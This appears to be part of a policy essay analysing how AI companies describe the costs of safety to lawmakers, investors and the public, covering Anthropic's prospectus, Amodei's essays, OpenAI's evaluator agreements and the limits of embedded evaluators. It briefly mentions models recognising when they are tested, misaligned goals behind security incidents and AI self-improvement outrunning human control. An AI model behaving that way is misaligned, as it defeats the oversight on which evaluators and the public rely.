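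Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small companies. The thresholds of $100 million for a model or $500 million in revenue exclude nearly every startup, but they also give growing companies a reason to stay below them. Exempt startups can still be harmed indirectly, because they build on open models from large companies such as Meta and would lose out if liability made Meta stop releasing them. Mozilla (2024), with the open-model organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, asked lawmakers in an open letter to allocate responsibility in a way that is "tailored and proportionate".

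The companies' conduct is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if it protected the leading developers. Anthropic used its influence to lighten its own duties, including by getting a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models removed. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because it could not use its new model while rivals caught up. The accusation of capture better fits fixed compliance duties, or a licensing agency that the leading companies helped to design.

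Open models remain the hardest case. SB 53 mainly requires their developers to publish plans and report incidents, which they can do as easily as other developers. A threshold like Amodei's, which blocks a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards, might forbid releasing its weights at all, since users can remove the safeguards. Opponents count that as a cost of regulation, but if a model really could help someone build a biological weapon, preventing its release is the purpose of the rule. The dispute is then about who decides that a model has become that dangerous and how good their tests are.

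## Do companies' cost claims change with the audience?

AI companies have told researchers that safety work improves a model, told lawmakers that the burden is manageable, and told the public that they gave up a great deal for safety. These statements can all be true because they often concern different costs. Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% was for the computing its classifiers use, its "reasonable burden" was the work of following a safety policy, and the sacrifices Amodei listed in October 2026 included lost sales and lost time. But companies choose which costs to talk about, and they stand to gain from each choice.

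### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an action that an insincere person would not find worth taking.

Suppose two companies both promise to hold back any dangerous model. One cares only about profit, and the other also cares about avoiding harm. The promise doesn't show outsiders which is which, since either company can make it. Then each finds a problem that would take a month to fix, at a cost of $500 million in lost sales (the numbers here are invented). A reputation for caution would bring either company $300 million in extra business. The company that cares only about profit would lose $200 million by waiting, so it launches. The careful company also values avoiding the harm at $400 million, which puts it $200 million ahead if it waits. It therefore waits, and outsiders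 can tell the two apart.

If b is the benefit to the company's reputation, c the cost of the delay, and v the value the company puts on safety for its own sake, a delay distinguishes the two companies when

b < c < b + v

If the delay had cost only $200 million, both companies would have waited for the publicity. A sacrifice is therefore informative only if it costs more than the company gets back, and outsiders seldom know either figure. The sacrifice also has to be voluntary, and Mowshowitz doubts that it was in several of Anthropic's cases.

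The cost of keeping a promise can also rise until c exceeds b + v and even a careful company backs out. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical timeline, points out that Anthropic made its binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. It doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the dates alone can't show that it did.

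Amodei's list of sacrifices includes both actions and claims. Delaying the release of Mythos was an action, but his estimate that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so is a claim he could exaggerate without losing anything.

### What each claim is worth

| Claim | What a company can gain from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work pays for itself | Sells the product as both safer and better | OpenAI's "negative alignment tax", 2023 |
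| The cost is small | Reassures customers that safeguards won't get in their way, and regulators that the company can comply | Anthropic's 1% for its classifiers, 2026 |
| The cost is large | Shows virtue, supports regulation or excuses a delay | OpenAI's "great cost and delays", 2026 |
| No company can bear the cost alone | Excuses carrying on, and passes the responsibility to governments | Anthropic's revised safety policy, 2026 |

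A claim deserves more trust when it works against the company making it, although a self-serving claim can still be true. In July 2024, Anthropic wanted California's lawmakers to lighten SB 1047. It called the cost of its own safety policy reasonable, even though complaining about that cost would have helped its case.

### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

Anthropic is the best company to test because it addressed the public, lawmakers and investors on the same subjects within six months. In early June, days after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing, its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that training models takes a lot of capital and that public markets suit such a business. Yang reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* ("Anthropic: High Computing Costs Are the Main Reason for Its IPO") that Anthropic published an article the same day urging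 leading developers to consider slowing down. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the call included Anthropic itself.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts the filing, which assumes that AI development will continue, with the article, in which Anthropic wanted the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it. The essay rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had already suffered real consequences for one of its safety positions. The two messages are also compatible, since a company can raise money to build models and still want governments to prepare a way to stop. But neither committed Anthropic to building more slowly.

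The autumn documents allow a closer comparison. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, and Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26. According to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026), the company priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on November 19. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later.

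| Subject | September essay | October prospectus | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up revenue | Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit" | Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against others | Anthropic has "given up revenue" and parts of its lead |
| Slowing down alone | Promises only to admit outside evaluators | The same, in Mowshowitz's reading | Announces a training delay and a 14-day wait |
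| Public benefit | An aim | A legal duty | A "mission" |
| AI that builds AI | To be pursued "very carefully, if at all" | The core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading | Partly acceptable, but dangerous if fully automatic |

The statements on revenue differ in substance as well as tone. In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to "prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". The prospectus allows profit to come first in some cases, because Anthropic writes there that it must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

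Anthropic had a reason to mention its sacrifices for safety less when it was selling shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety, but he also titled one part of his analysis "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits".

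Anthropic's public benefit duty is binding, but experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law doesn't let members of the public sue to enforce the duty. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if together they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 shares.

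The duty may mainly allow directors to make sacrifices. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

Anthropic's new shareholders will also find it hard to force a choice on the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor who dislikes a safety delay can sell their shares but probably can't prevent the delay. The arrangement protects the founders' judgment more than safety because, as Mowshowitz notes, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

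The prospectus takes the same position as the September essay on slowing down unilaterally. Anthropic's public position changed in November, when Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait without making either conditional on what rivals did. He still called pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". Investors had an accurate account when they bought, unless Anthropic had decided on the delay before the listing. In that case, they bought without knowing about it, though the shares rose when Amodei announced it.

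The statements about AI that builds AI are the hardest to reconcile. In September, Amodei wrote that this process could outrun human control and had to be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that the process was the core of its plan and that the company would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve it. That dependence would make it hard for Anthropic to give up the process, an option Amodei's "if at all" had left open.

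Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its safety research, Nolan reports. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes its warnings to investors that flaws in one model could pass to later ones, and that the company might recognise a sharp speed-up in its own progress only in hindsight.

The November essay narrows the gap. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei distinguishes everyday uses of AI in research from models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Anthropic's plan could rely on the everyday uses alone. But investors could not estimate what this restraint might cost without knowing where the company draws the line.

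### What a difference in tone can prove

A difference in tone doesn't prove insincerity, because lawyers write risk factors to limit liability. They list remote dangers beside likely ones, in the same conditional language, and seldom give probabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in Anthropic's filing. The company may have been hiding his fears from investors, or its lawyers may have refused to put a personal guess in a legal document.

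The alarming passages are equally weak evidence of sincerity. A company afraid of lawsuits would mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" whether or not its leaders worried about them. The description of the business plan is stronger evidence, because Anthropic chose what to promote there and could face lawsuits if it misled investors. After the listing, shareholders could also sue over a false statement in one of Amodei's essays, which makes his November account of the training delay somewhat more credible.

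A prospectus also shouldn't be expected to give a full account of public harm, because securities law requires it to describe risks to investors, not to the public. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes Anthropic for writing little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI to cover them.

Anthropic's dealings with Congress are harder to excuse as legal caution. Calvin, whose criticism prompted Amodei's list of sacrifices, cited a letter in which the company blamed its models' security incidents on "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. A misconfiguration is easier to fix than misaligned goals, which would require the slow research for which Amodei wanted more time. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

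Calvin also criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. In November, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei had agreed in October that Anthropic could have handled both the letter and the bill better. His November position may therefore have been a correction, not just a message tailored to a different audience.

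### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with its other statements. In August it complained publicly of "great cost and delays" while assuring customers that they wouldn't pay for its monitoring, but it didn't say in either statement how much investors are paying.

OpenAI talks about cost differently when lawmakers are involved. It opposed SB 1047 and objected to lasting government limits on releases, yet Altman said in September that pacing would be worth its cost. OpenAI seems more willing to accept costs it chooses than costs governments impose. That position is coherent, but it makes the public depend on OpenAI's choices.

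Huxiu reports that Altman also gave safety as a reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026, calling a listing unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished. OpenAI had commercial reasons to wait too, since it didn't expect a profit until at least 2030 and was losing new business customers to Anthropic, so giving up the money a listing would raise is less of a costly signal than it looks. By contrast, Huxiu reports that people familiar with the matter thought the debate over safety strengthened the case for Anthropic's listing, because public companies face stricter disclosure rules and outside scrutiny.

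Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's access for outside evaluators is easier to check. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but agreed to terms that fall short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

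Google DeepMind has said less about its safety costs. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in September that Amodei's proposal pointed in the right direction, and its safety framework also calls for industry-wide security. Yet Google fought SB 1047, which would have set common duties for large developers. These positions could be consistent if Google wanted common standards but disliked that particular bill. Advertising and cloud services dominate the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, so they would be unlikely to show the cost of a delayed model.

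### Was the slowdown a commercial retreat?

Some critics suspected that the companies wanted to slow down for business reasons. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, appeared three days after Amodei's first essay and listed several possible benefits. The companies could recover some of their enormous spending and concentrate on profit. If their models stopped improving, they could cite a safety pause as the reason. Expensive standards and limits on chip exports might hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, and voluntary restraint could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence.

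Some of the facts fit this explanation. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slowdown, and a leader has the most to gain if everyone stays in their current position. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it has strong reason to care about profit.

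A company in retreat would normally be short of money or planning to build less, and Anthropic appeared to be neither. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. The filing shows a loss of about $80 billion, but he attributes this to an accounting adjustment to convertible notes after the stock rose in value. According to Karpf, the company was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Its computing commitments make sense only if it expects to keep growing, and they would make a long slowdown very damaging.

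A hidden plateau is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. Models kept improving through the autumn, and Amodei wanted to slow down because progress had become much faster since the summer. OpenAI was losing money, so it had more to gain from cutting its spending. But stopping a training run saves little once a company has paid for the chips, and OpenAI's pauses followed security problems that it had to fix anyway.

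The evidence shows that the leading companies could benefit from a slowdown through weaker Chinese competition and milder laws, but not that they slowed down for that reason. These benefits would exist even if the companies were sincere. Anthropic's legislative proposals make it harder to believe that avoiding regulation was its main motive, because Amodei wants the government to be able to block the company's own models, though he might still prefer that to a ban.

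### What outsiders can check

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to be embedded inside a company because testing only the finished model comes too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened earlier in development, some risks depend on a company's procedures, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Testing the finished model also can't reveal costs such as a postponed experiment.

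The companies have mostly asked evaluators to examine dangers, not costs. Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Outsiders would need that kind of information to work out what a training delay cost.

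OpenAI's terms are similar. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The run's records, which METR can access, might also show whether a pause interrupted the work, but checking for this isn't part of METR's assignment.

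Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away. These objections matter most when an evaluator has to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and less when it only has to confirm a date or a percentage.

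Disclosure laws don't currently require AI companies to publish what they spend on safety. California and New York require safety plans and incident reports, which describe precautions but not their cost. As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish audited accounts, but American accounting rules don't require it to list safety spending separately. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on the goals they set and their progress toward them. Anthropic could include safety costs in that report, but its board chooses what to measure.

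A few figures would make the main claims testable:

| Claim | Figures needed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring takes 20% extra computing | The share of all computing the company monitors, and the overhead for each type of work |
| A safety delay lasted six weeks | The training schedule before and after the decision, and how the company used the reserved chips |
| Safeguards lost us customers | How many customers left or declined for that reason, and what similar customers spend |
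| We devote many resources to safety | Staff and computing, under a definition of safety work fixed in advance |

Evaluators could publish some of these figures as ranges without exposing trade secrets. For example, METR could report that Anthropic moved 70–80% of the computing power reserved for its delayed training run to other capabilities work. In that case, the delay would have slowed the company's progress much less than six weeks suggests. If most of the computing power went to alignment research or sat unused, Amodei's claim of a substantial sacrifice would be stronger. The company should give the evaluator its original schedule before announcing a delay, so that it can't choose a more flattering baseline afterwards.
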